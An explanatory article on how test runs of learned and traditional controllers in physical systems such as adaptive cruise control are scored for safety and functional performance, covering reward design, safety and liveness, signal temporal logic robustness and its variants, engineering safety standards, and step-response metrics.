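# Measuring safety and performance together in AI-controlled physical systems

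## What does a learned controller do, and what does a test run record?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or physical process that software continuously controls, such as a car with driver assistance, a chemical reactor, a wind turbine or an insulin pump. Engineers have traditionally written this software by hand, using equations that describe how the machine behaves. Increasingly, they instead train a neural network, which learns from data or from trial and error which command to give in each situation. Testers need to find out whether the system stayed within its safety limits and whether it did its job. They use the same recordings to check both, and a change to the software can improve safety while worsening performance, or the reverse.

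### The closed loop

Control engineers call the machine itself the plant. Sensors measure it, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as a throttle, a brake or a pump carry the command out. The plant moves to a new state, the sensors measure that, and the cycle starts again. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the cycle with three equations, in which k counts the time steps:

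- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k) describes the plant. Its next state depends on its present state x, the command u and disturbances w, such as a gust of wind.
- y_k = h(x_k, n_k) describes the sensors. The measurement y reflects the state, with some noise n.
- u_k = π(y_k, r_k) describes the controller, or policy, π. It computes the command from the measurement and a reference r, such as the speed a driver has chosen.

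Learning changes only π. A learned controller is still harder to test than, say, a network that labels photographs, because each command affects the controller's next input. A small error at one step can put the plant into a state that training never covered, and the errors can grow from there. Testers therefore have to run the whole loop, in simulation or on the real machine, and look at what the plant did.

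The PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller is the oldest of the common designs. It adds three weighted terms: the present error, the accumulated past error, and the error's rate of change, which serves as a crude forecast. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict its behaviour over a short horizon. At each step, it computes the best sequence of commands within given constraints, applies the first command, and repeats the process. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network issues commands, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the network to maximise the total reward. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes both reinforcement learning and a shortcut, in which engineers record a PID or MPC controller at work and train a network to imitate it.

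Reinforcement learning is attractive because it needs little prior knowledge. MPC depends on the quality of its model, and a good model may not exist for a machine that has many moving parts or that makes and breaks contact with the ground. In the most common form of reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and a list of possible states and actions, but no equations of motion. Schoellig and colleagues credit the method with opening up control problems that are high-dimensional, non-smooth and complex, but their comparison of method families lists the guarantees of this form as "none intrinsic". An MPC controller has its safety limits written into the optimisation it solves at every step, whereas a learned controller respects them only as far as it learned to in training. Test runs are therefore much more important for checking that a learned controller is safe.

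### Adaptive cruise control as an example

Ordinary cruise control holds a speed. Adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from the car ahead, which engineers call the lead car. Researchers often study it on a simulation model from MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB and Simulink engineering software, and MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control* sets out the details. Three signals matter most: the gap to the lead car, d_rel, which a radar measures; the car's own speed, v_ego; and the speed the driver has chosen, v_set, which is 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the model. The required gap grows with speed:

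d_safe = 10 m + 1.4 s × v_ego

A stationary car thus needs a gap of 10 m, a car at 20 m/s needs 38 m, and a car at 30 m/s needs 52 m. While d_rel is at least d_safe, the system's goal is to hold v_set. When d_rel falls below d_safe, the goal is to restore the safe gap. The controller's only command is an acceleration between −3 and +2 m/s².

In the standard set-up the car starts at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car that is doing 25 m/s. Simple arithmetic gives the first five seconds of one possible run, if the lead car holds its speed, the controller commands full acceleration throughout and the engine responds at once:

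| Time (s) | v_ego (m/s) | d_rel (m) | d_safe (m) | d_rel − d_safe (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 38 | +2 |
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 40.8 | +3.2 |
| 2 | 24 | 46 | 43.6 | +2.4 |
| 3 | 26 | 46 | 46.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 28 | 44 | 49.2 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 52 | −12 |

A run's record is a longer table of this kind. The simulation samples every tenth of a second, so a 60-second run yields 600 time steps, each with the gap, the speeds of both cars and the commanded acceleration. In this example, the gap after five seconds is still 40 m, but the car is now 12 m too close because it is going faster and needs a larger gap.

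MathWorks has published an example run for each type of controller. In the 80-second MPC run, the car accelerates hard for three seconds, eases off as the lead car limits it, and never comes closer than d_safe. *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* uses DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In that run, the car reaches 30 m/s after about eight seconds and holds that speed, but after 30 seconds the gap drops below d_safe. The runs differ in length and starting position, so they are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

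The learned controller receives the car's own speed, the difference between that speed and a reference speed, and the running total of that difference. It does not receive the gap to the lead car. Separate logic compares that gap, d_rel, with d_safe and sets the reference speed to v_set if there is room, or to the lower of v_set and the lead car's speed if there is not. A tester who logged only the network's inputs and outputs could not check the gap.

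### Requirement, metric, reward and harm

The word "safe" can refer to any of four things in such an experiment.

A safety requirement is a condition on the recorded signals, here that d_rel never falls below d_safe. Whoever sets the requirement could choose a different condition. For example, MathWorks' *Train RL Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control with Constraint Enforcement*, which uses the same vehicle models, requires a gap of at least 5 m and a speed between 10 and 30.5 m/s. The run in the table breaks the d_safe requirement just before the third second but stays within the MathWorks limits throughout.

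A metric is a rule that turns a record into a score, and one requirement can have several metrics. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared learned and traditional controllers on nine industrial models, counting how many of 100 simulated runs kept the required gap from beginning to end. Xie and colleagues instead measured the share of time steps at which the gap was sufficient. The run in the table fails by the first metric and scores about 58% by the second. A third metric is the worst shortfall, −12 m in this run, which is roughly the robustness score used in signal temporal logic.

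Rewards belong to training. In MathWorks' learned example the reward at each time step is

r = −(0.1 e² + u²) + M

where e is the difference from the reference speed, u is the previous acceleration command, and M is 1 if the speed is within 0.5 m/s of the reference and 0 otherwise. The gap does not appear in it. Suppose the car sits 40 m behind a lead car and both do 25 m/s. The required gap is 45 m, so every time step is a violation. But the reference is now the lead car's speed, the error is zero, no acceleration is necessary, and the controller collects +1 per step, the highest reward there is. The reward that Song and colleagues describe for their own cruise controllers does penalise a short gap, so the omission is a design choice and no necessity of the method.

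The reward that training maximises can be a poor measure of success. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that at least 13 rewarded hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, along with the outcomes that matter. A penalty for changing lanes can backfire because it also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Most of the papers with such hints that they studied closely compared the trained controllers using only metrics other than reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise warns that an ill-defined reward can produce unsafe driving when safety and efficiency compete.

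Knox and colleagues also devised a simple check for reward functions, which compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with leaving the car parked. Practically everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate totals gave the crash a higher total reward.

MathWorks' formula fails the same kind of check. A car that stands still for 60 seconds with a clear road ahead is 30 m/s below its reference, so it loses 90 points per step and 54,000 in all. If the car in the table holds 30 m/s after the fifth second, it hits the lead car eight seconds later, and the simulation stops with a total of about −580. Training would produce neither behavior, because following the lead car scores far higher than both, but the totals still don't rank the two by safety.

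Finally, harm means the collision and injuries that the requirement is meant to prevent. A violation can occur well before a collision is close. At the fifth second the table shows a shortfall of 12 m, but the cars are still 40 m apart, and braking at the permitted 3 m/s² would remove the speed difference in under two seconds. Harm can also occur without a recorded violation. If the car brakes hard to protect its gap and the driver behind runs into it, none of the signals in the table would register the accident.

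### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) drew a similar distinction between avoiding the bad and achieving the good. It divided the properties one has to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The usual paraphrases are "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens". "Bad" here referred to incorrect program behavior, not injury. Lamport's example of a safety property was that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and the matching liveness property was that it does stop.

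*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation could bring it back into P. The bad thing is irremediable.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P. It is never too late for the good thing.

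They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The car reaches 30 m/s, and keeps its distance until it does" combines one of each and is neither kind by itself.

If the controller leaves the car parked 40 m behind the lead car, the required gap d_safe stays at 10 m because the car's speed is zero. When the lead car drives off, the gap only grows, so the requirement d_rel ≥ d_safe always holds. The liveness property "the car eventually reaches v_set" fails because the car never moves. A test of the distance requirement alone would give this useless controller a perfect score.

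Test recordings are finite, so they can show that a safety property has failed but never that a liveness property has, as Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç point out in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*. A car that has stood still for 60 seconds might still set off in the sixty-first. Testers can get around this by setting a deadline, but Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a demand for something good within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property. It fits Alpern and Schneider's definition because once 50 seconds have passed without the car reaching its speed, nothing it does later can repair the failure. The formal distinction between safety and liveness is therefore different from the distinction between safety and functional performance in a test report. "Reach 30 m/s within 50 seconds" is formally a safety property, even though it describes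 performance and doesn't protect anyone from harm.

Song and colleagues included such a deadline in their benchmark to catch controllers that satisfy the safety requirement by being too cautious. For cruise control, v_ego must reach at least 1 m/s at some moment in a 50-second run. The parked car fails this test, but a car that crawls along at 1 m/s passes. Any car that is already moving when the run begins, as in MathWorks' standard set-up, also passes, whatever the controller does afterwards.

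## How is the safety of a run scored?

Safety scores usually start from the margin, the amount by which a run meets or misses its safety requirement at each time step. For adaptive cruise control, this is d_rel − d_safe, which is negative during a violation. Testers can reduce a run's margins to a single score in several ways, which can rank the same two runs differently.

### Counting, timing and measuring violations

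Three invented runs illustrate the disagreement. Each has ten samples of the margin, one second apart.

- Run X: +5 m throughout, except for a single −8 m in the middle.
- Run Y: −1 m for five samples in a row, then +5 m for the other five.
- Run Z: +0.5 m throughout.

| Score | X | Y | Z | Better of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | fail | fail | pass | tie |
| Share of samples that are safe | 90% | 50% | 100% | X |
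| Number of violating samples | 1 | 5 | 0 | X |
| Longest violation | 1 s | 5 s | none | X |
| Worst margin | −8 m | −1 m | +0.5 m | Y |
| Summed depth (total of all shortfalls) | 8 m | 5 m | 0 m | Y |

X scores better than Y if the tester counts violations or measures how long they last, because X breaks the requirement for one sample and Y for five. Y scores better on worst margin and summed depth because its shortfalls are shallow. Both rankings are defensible. During its one-second violation, X has much less room to brake if the lead car stops suddenly. Y is only a metre too close, but for five times as long, so the lead car is more likely to stop during that time. Z beats both on every score in the table, but it only barely meets the requirement.

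"Number of violations" can mean the number of violating samples or the number of continuous violations. Y has five violating samples but only one continuous violation. If those samples alternated with good ones, Y would have five separate one-second violations, with the same worst margin and summed depth. The sample count and summed depth also depend on the sampling rate. At ten samples per second, as in the MathWorks model, the same drive would have 50 violating samples and a summed depth of 50 m. Multiplying both by the time between samples gives 5 seconds of violation and 5 metre-seconds of depth at either rate.

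Song and colleagues treat keeping the gap as a "hard" safety requirement, which a run either passes or fails. For a "soft" requirement, such as staying within the driver's set speed, they record the average and maximum error over the moments of violation. Averaging over only those moments can give a worse run a better score. For example, X has one violation, which is 8 m deep. If its nine good samples had been −1 m instead of +5 m, the average depth would fall from 8 m to 1.7 m, even though the car would have been too close for the whole run.

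### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. Its smallest units are predicates, which compare a quantity with a threshold, such as d_rel − d_safe ≥ 0. Engineers join predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and add time with operators such as "always" and "eventually", each of which can carry a time window. The cruise control requirement in Song and colleagues' benchmark reads

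always_[0,50] (d_rel ≥ d_safe)

which means that the gap is sufficient at every moment from 0 to 50 seconds.

On a plain reading, such a formula is either satisfied or not. In 2010, Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, objected that this discards information that matters in a physical system. A signal that slightly exceeds its limit fails in the same way as one that far exceeds it, and an event that happens just after its deadline counts the same as one that never happens. Sensor noise, numerical error and guesswork in the thresholds all make it useful to know how narrowly a run passed or failed.

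Robustness, written ρ, answers this with a number. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. The rules work upward from the predicates:

- A predicate f(x) ≥ 0 has robustness f(x(t)), the margin at time t.
- "Not φ" has robustness −ρ(φ).
- "φ₁ and φ₂" has the smaller of the two values, min(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂)).
- "φ₁ or φ₂" has the larger of the two, max(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂)).
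- "Always φ" over a window has the minimum of ρ(φ) over all times in the window.
- "Eventually φ" over a window has the maximum of ρ(φ) over all times in the window.

Robustness is a minimum for "and" and "always", because one failure violates them, and a maximum for "or" and "eventually", because one success satisfies them. The language's "until" operator requires one condition to hold until another becomes true, and its robustness combines minimums and maximums.

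For the gap requirement, robustness is the worst margin during the run: −8 for X, −1 for Y and +0.5 for Z. A speed limit is scored the same way. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard model of a car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks just below 120 in that period scores +0.42, while one that goes slightly over scores −0.21. The passing run also exceeds 120, but only after the first 20 seconds, so this doesn't affect its score.

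Formulas that combine the operators can change the ranking again. Song and colleagues include a recovery requirement for cruise control that whenever the margin is below 0.2 m, it must return to at least 0.2 m within one second. In STL, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness at each sample is the larger of the present margin and the margin one second later, minus 0.2 m. The run's score is the smallest of these values. X recovers from −8 m to +5 m in one second, so it scores +4.8. Z scores +0.3. Y is still at −1 m one second after its violation begins, so it scores −1.2. X has the deepest violation but now the best score, because a violation of any depth meets this requirement if it is short.

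Signal temporal logic (STL) can express goals other than safety. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (2021) uses a robust form of STL to score learned controllers on how well they fly a small drone after a partial motor failure or in gusts of wind.

### What the number guarantees

The idea behind robustness is older than these STL formulas. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) used a closely related language, metric temporal logic. They compared two signals under the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals obeyed the rule, but one only just did, and a little added noise made it fail. They therefore defined a signal's robustness degree as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before the verdict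 changes. Any other signal that stays inside a tube of that size around the original gets the same verdict.

Z would therefore still pass even if the margin at every sample were wrong by up to, but not including, 0.5 m. That allowance is small. The required gap grows by 1.4 m for each extra metre per second of speed, so a speedometer reading 0.36 m/s too low would use it up.

The true width of the tube is hard to compute because it depends on the set of all signals that satisfy the requirement. The minimum and maximum rules give an estimate that Fainekos and Pappas proved is never too high, though it can be too low. Suppose a signal stays at zero, and the requirement is that it always lies either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before it violated the requirement. The rules give 1 because they measure the distance to the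 edge of each range separately. The estimate is exact when a run satisfies a requirement built only from "and" and "always", as most simple safety requirements are. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive because the signal is on the boundary, where the slightest change could determine whether it satisfies the requirement.

### One instant decides the value

A minimum over time depends on a single moment, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time. They use it in falsification, the automated search for inputs that break a requirement. After each simulation, they give a language model the signal values at that moment, and the model proposes the next input to try. The critical time is useful for diagnosis, but the score leaves out the rest of the run. If Y had been 1 m too close for one second instead of five, its robustness would still be −1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues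 (2025) likewise point out in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* that standard robustness cannot distinguish one isolated glitch from severe, repeated violations.

"Eventually" has a similar problem because its robustness depends only on the signal's maximum. Donzé and Maler drew three signals that each had to become positive at some point within a window. One was positive for much of the window, another had a brief spike, and the third became positive so late that a slight delay would have made it fail. All three had the same robustness because they reached the same peak.

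They proposed a second measure, time robustness, which is the amount by which events in the signal could shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. Unlike ordinary robustness, it reflects duration and timing but not depth. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) found neither measure suitable for planning how an automated car should pass a broken-down vehicle, which requires leaving its lane. In their example, one manoeuvre returns to the lane afterwards and another does not, but both stray equally far across the line, so their ordinary robustness is identical.

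Their score adds the depth of a violation to its remaining duration, with the duration divided by the length of the run and multiplied by a weight w. A small weight leads the planner to prefer shallow violations, and a large one leads it to prefer short ones. On the ten-sample runs, X scores −8 whatever the weight, because its violation ends immediately. Y scores −(1 + 4w/9), because its violation lasts for four of the nine time steps that remain when it begins. The two scores are equal when w is about 16 m. The weight makes the choice between X and Y explicit, but someone still has to decide how many metres of depth a second of violation is worth.

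Scoring a run by its single worst moment suits a requirement that must never fail, because the tester needs to know that moment and the guarantee about disturbances depends on it. It is a greater limitation when the tester wants to compare two failing runs or see whether a modified controller has reduced its violations.

### Mixed units in one formula

Most systems have several safety requirements, and testers often join them with "and" to make one formula. The robustness of that formula is the smallest of the requirements' margins, even though the margins may have different units. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep its heading within 90° of the road's direction and stay less than 2 m from the centre line. Suppose the car is 10° off course and 0.5 m from the centre. Its margins are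 80 (degrees) and 1.5 (metres), so the robustness is 1.5. If the car turned to 88° off course, almost sideways across the road, at the same distance from the centre, the robustness would still be 1.5.

Converting the angle to radians changes which requirement sets the score. The 80° margin becomes 1.40, which is now the smaller number, so the heading sets the score. When the car satisfies both requirements, the one with the smaller numerical scale sets the score and the other has no effect. When the car breaks both, the one with the larger scale can set the score instead. For example, a heading of 100° and a distance of 3 m give margins of −10 and −1 in degrees and metres, so the score is −10.

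In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe the scale problem, in which one term of a score masks another because their values differ greatly in size. Their example is a rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine is turning at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine term runs into the thousands and the speed term into the tens, so one can completely mask the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the masking worse. Adding or multiplying the terms, as some researchers had proposed, does not solve the problem.

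The scale problem is most serious in falsification, because the search looks for lower robustness values and gets no guidance from a requirement whose value is hidden. Instead of combining the values, Zhang and colleagues' method tries to break one requirement at a time and measures progress relative to the values that requirement has already produced. It treats the choice of requirement as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying each one often enough to learn how promising it is. With this method, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

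Shi and colleagues address a related difficulty in learned controllers. If one requirement is easy to break, a search on the combined formula tends to break it repeatedly and overlook the others. Their tool usually selects the requirement that looks most promising and sometimes picks one at random. On eight control systems, the violations it found covered 137.7% more of the individual requirements than those found by an established tool. A tester who only wants to describe a finished run can simply report the robustness of each requirement separately, in its own unit.

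### Averages, weights and cumulative time

Many researchers have tried to fix robustness by replacing the minimum and maximum with something that reflects the whole run. An ordinary average does not work as a safety score, because time spent far from danger cancels out a violation. The average margin is 3.7 m for X, 2 m for Y and 0.5 m for Z, so Z, the only run that meets the requirement, comes last.

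Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this by treating passing and failing runs separately. They first rescale every signal to lie between −1 and 1, which also makes signals with different units comparable. If a run breaks an "always" requirement, they add up its negative margins and divide by the total number of samples, N:

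η = (1/N) × (sum of the negative margins)

If the run satisfies the requirement, they use a geometric mean of all N margins m₁ to m_N instead:

η = [(1 + m₁)(1 + m₂) … (1 + m_N)]^(1/N) − 1

The result has the same sign as ordinary robustness, so a failing run can never outscore a passing one. With the example margins divided by 10 m to bring them into range, X scores −0.08, Y scores −0.05 and Z scores +0.05. A failing run's score is its summed depth divided by the number of samples. Among passing runs, the score can separate those with the same worst margin. For example, a run with one sample at +0.5 m and nine at +5 m has the same worst margin as Z but scores about 0.45.

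Success is scored with a geometric mean because it is sensitive to unevenness. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains that a single moment near violation therefore lowers the score. The arithmetic mean suits "eventually", where one very good moment should count for a lot.

However, an averaged score no longer measures how large a disturbance a run can tolerate. The run with nine comfortable samples scores nine times as high as Z, but an error of just over 0.5 m at the wrong moment would cause a violation in either run. Averaging also dilutes violations in long runs. If X continued for another 90 seconds at +5 m, its averaged score would shrink from −0.08 to −0.008, while its worst margin would remain −8 m.

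Averaging across several requirements can also understate a violation. Halder and colleagues give an example in which one requirement is broken by 100 and another is barely met, by 0.1. One averaged version scores the pair at −50, half the size of the actual violation, and you can't tell from the score which requirement failed. They therefore combine depth and duration only within each predicate, and keep the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else.

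Other versions multiply each requirement's robustness by a weight for its importance. Halder and colleagues' review of weighting in motion planning found that suitable weights vary greatly with the driving situation, that people easily misinterpret weights, and that weights often work only once the signals share a scale. Rescaling involves a similar judgement, because if an engineer takes the possible range of the gap to be 100 m instead of 200 m, each metre of shortfall counts twice as much relative to the other requirements.

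Some variants exist mainly to make computation easier. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) introduced an averaged robustness for model predictive control, which turns the controller's planning into a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, provided that the requirement contains no "or". Others replace the minimum with a smooth approximation,

min(a₁, …, a_N) ≈ −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_N))

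which suits optimisers that follow gradients. The approximation improves as β grows, but with β = 1 run Z would score about −1.8 despite passing. The sign of a published robustness value is therefore a reliable verdict only if the reader knows which version produced it.

Chen and colleagues take a different approach and change the language instead of the scoring. They add an operator to STL that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window, whether or not that time is continuous. Ordinary STL cannot express such a requirement, although real regulations contain them. IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting solar panels and other small generators to the grid, limits how long they may cause excess voltage in any one-minute window:

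| Voltage, as a multiple of the normal peak | Maximum total time per minute |
|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | none |
| 1.7 or more | 1.6 ms |
| 1.4 or more | 3 ms |
| 1.3 or more | 16 ms |

The standard allows less time at higher voltages. Chen and colleagues also mention the artificial pancreas, an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, where episodes of low blood sugar may each be brief but still happen too often. A similar rule for the cruise control example might require a sufficient gap for at least nine of the ten seconds, in which case X would pass and Y would fail. Adding a second condition, that the margin never drops below −5 m, would make X fail as well. Limits like these keep depth and duration separate, and an engineer can read them without knowing a formula for combining the two.

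### Safety in engineering standards

All of these scores measure how well a recorded run kept to a requirement. Engineering standards use the word "safety" for something broader, namely freedom from unacceptable risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the United States' scientific academies, sets out the terms, which it adapts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for the authors of standards:

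- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- Risk depends on both how often harm occurs and how severe it is.
- Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context.
- A system is safe when its risk is below the tolerable level.

Every system carries some risk, so the report calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. By the report's definition, a safe system can still have violations in some runs, and passing every test run doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

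Severity depends on facts that the margin leaves out, such as the lead car's speed. Suppose X's worst moment comes at 30 m/s, where the required gap is 52 m and the actual gap is 44 m. The margin is −8 m whatever the lead car is doing. If the lead car is also travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is not shrinking. If the lead car has hit something and stopped, X would crash into it at about 25 m/s, because the controller's strongest braking of 3 m/s² needs 150 m to stop the car. Z's positive margin would not protect it much either. At the same speed, with a gap of 52.5 m, it would hit the stopped car at about 24 m/s. Z has no violations partly because the lead car did nothing unexpected in those ten seconds.

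The score also leaves out how likely a run's conditions are. The conditions that produced X might arise once in a million kilometres and those that produced Y on every trip, in which case Y's shallow violations could contribute more to the total risk. Runs from falsification are especially uninformative about likelihood, because the search picks harmful inputs regardless of how common they are. Estimating how often rare violations occur requires many runs under representative conditions. Aviation can express its safety as a rate because it has a long record of actual flights. The National Academies put the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, equivalent to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

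The National Academies describe the tolerable level as the outcome of a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. It cannot be calculated from the signals, and it varies with use, so the same aircraft may have different levels in commercial and military service. Standards turn this level into design requirements. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, and higher levels require more redundancy and stricter testing. Traffic lights might need level 1, and the computers that control an aircraft's flight surfaces might need level 4. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles.

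These standards concentrate on faults and failures, but a learned controller can cause harm even when every component works as designed, if it meets a situation its training did not prepare it for. ISO 21448 addresses such risks in road vehicles, whether they come from conditions beyond the system's capabilities or from foreseeable misuse.

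## How is functional performance scored?

Most controllers are meant to bring some quantity, such as a car's speed or a drone's height, to a chosen value and keep it there. Performance scores therefore usually start from the tracking error, e = r − y, where r is the chosen value, called the reference, and y is the actual value. Errors count in both directions, so driving 1 m/s above the set speed is as inaccurate as driving 1 m/s below it. Safety is scored differently, because a car can exceed its required safety margin by any amount without penalty.

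### Scoring a step response

Engineers often test a controller with a step, a sudden change in the reference. Real references rarely jump like this, as Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, concedes, but the response reveals a lot about the system. Suppose the cruise control car is doing 20 m/s on an empty road when the driver selects 30 m/s. These invented samples are one second apart:

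| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Error e (m/s) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Command u (m/s²) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Some measures summarise the error over the whole run. With N samples spaced Δt apart, they are:

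- Mean absolute error: (1/N) Σ|e| = 3.22 m/s
- Maximum error: max|e| = 10 m/s
- Integrated absolute error (IAE): Σ|e| Δt = 32.2 m
- Integrated squared error (ISE): Σe² Δt = 221.5 m²/s
- Integrated time-weighted absolute error (ITAE): Σt|e| Δt = 55.3 m·s

The maximum error is not useful here because it equals the size of the step, which no controller could avoid. It is more useful when a hill or a gust of wind disturbs a car that is already at its set speed. The three integrals emphasise different parts of the run. The first three samples contribute 90% of the ISE, 75% of the IAE and 36% of the ITAE, which gives more weight to errors that persist.

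Other measures describe the shape of the response:

- Rise time is the time taken to get from 10% to 90% of the step. The car passes 21 m/s at 0.5 s and 29 m/s at 4.5 s, so its rise time is 4 s.
- Overshoot is how far the response goes past the reference, as a share of the step. The car peaks 1 m/s too high after a 10 m/s step, an overshoot of 10%.
- Settling time is how long the response takes to enter a band around the reference for good. With a band of 5% of the step, or ±0.5 m/s, it is 8 s.
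- Steady-state error is whatever error remains at the end, here 0.3 m/s.

Published definitions vary enough to change these numbers. Sarhadi measures rise time from 0 to 100%, which gives 5 s. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) divides overshoot by the reference itself, which would turn the car's 10% into 3.3%. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), a study of controllers that hold a fusion device's plasma in position, uses "overshoot" to mean the largest error in either direction. The car never settles in this run if the 2% band is around the reference, but it settles at 8 s if the band is around its final speed, as in *Benchmarking Spiking Neurons for Linear Quadratic Regulator Control* (2025).

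A controller can also track well by working its actuators too hard. Control effort, Σ|u| Δt, is 11.7 m/s for this run. The total variation of the command, which adds up the size of every change in u, including the initial jump from 0 to 2, is 4.8 m/s². Sarhadi recommends reporting both, along with the peak command, because real actuators can move only so far and so fast.

The quadratic cost combines error and effort in one number:

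J = Σ(Q e² + R u²) Δt

The designer chooses the weights Q and R. With both at 1, error adds 221.5 and effort adds 21.3, for a total of 242.8. Effort makes up less than 1% of the total when Q = 10 and R = 1, and 49% when Q = 1 and R = 10. For a plant with linear equations, engineers can directly calculate the controller that minimises this total, using a method called the linear quadratic regulator.

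### Completing the task

Users care about more than how closely a machine follows its reference. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, travel time, fuel use, vehicle wear and passenger experience, as well as collisions and obedience to the law. Driving benchmarks commonly measure progress as the share of a route the car completes.

Scoring task completion requires a definition of success. *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025) used 1,000 ten-second runs to test controllers for a drone that balances a ball. A run counted as a success if the ball ended within 1 cm of its target. The study also measured how long the ball took to come within 2 cm of the target and stay there. The learned controller succeeded in every run. One PID controller scored nearly as well on both measures, but its commands oscillated rapidly, which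 neither measure captures.

In the step response, the car covers about 272 m in ten seconds, compared with 300 m at a constant 30 m/s. The overshoot accounts for 2.2 m of that distance, which counts as extra progress but also increases the integrated absolute error. Control effort is only a rough guide to energy use, since it treats braking like accelerating. Engineers often measure comfort by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jerk and for jittery steering or throttle among the comfort terms researchers have put into rewards.

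### Performance as a temporal requirement

Signal temporal logic and its relatives can express many of these measures as pass-or-fail requirements. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, did this for a simulated airliner. When the autopilot raises the airspeed from 230 to 235 m/s, the speed must settle within 5% of the step, or 0.25 m/s, in at most 20 seconds:

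eventually_[0,20] always (|v − 235| ≤ 0.25)

The steady-state requirement drops "eventually" and applies the same band from a fixed time onwards. The aircraft must also rise from 10% to 90% of the step within 12 seconds and overshoot by no more than 10%. Control engineers often define such tolerances relative to the signal's final value, which a monitor cannot measure until the run is over. Bozzano and colleagues therefore use the size of the step, which is known from the start.

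For the car, a similar requirement might be to settle within ±0.5 m/s of the target speed by the eighth second. The run passes with a remaining error of 0.3 m/s, which gives a robustness of +0.2 m/s. But a recording that stops soon after the deadline would be weak evidence that the car stays within that range.

These formulas also assume a step change in the reference, so they do not apply when the reference changes gradually along a ramp, as it does in many tests (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026, *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*). Mandrioli et al. instead describe a signal by how strongly it varies at different frequencies. An overshoot then appears as a frequency that is stronger in the output than in the reference.

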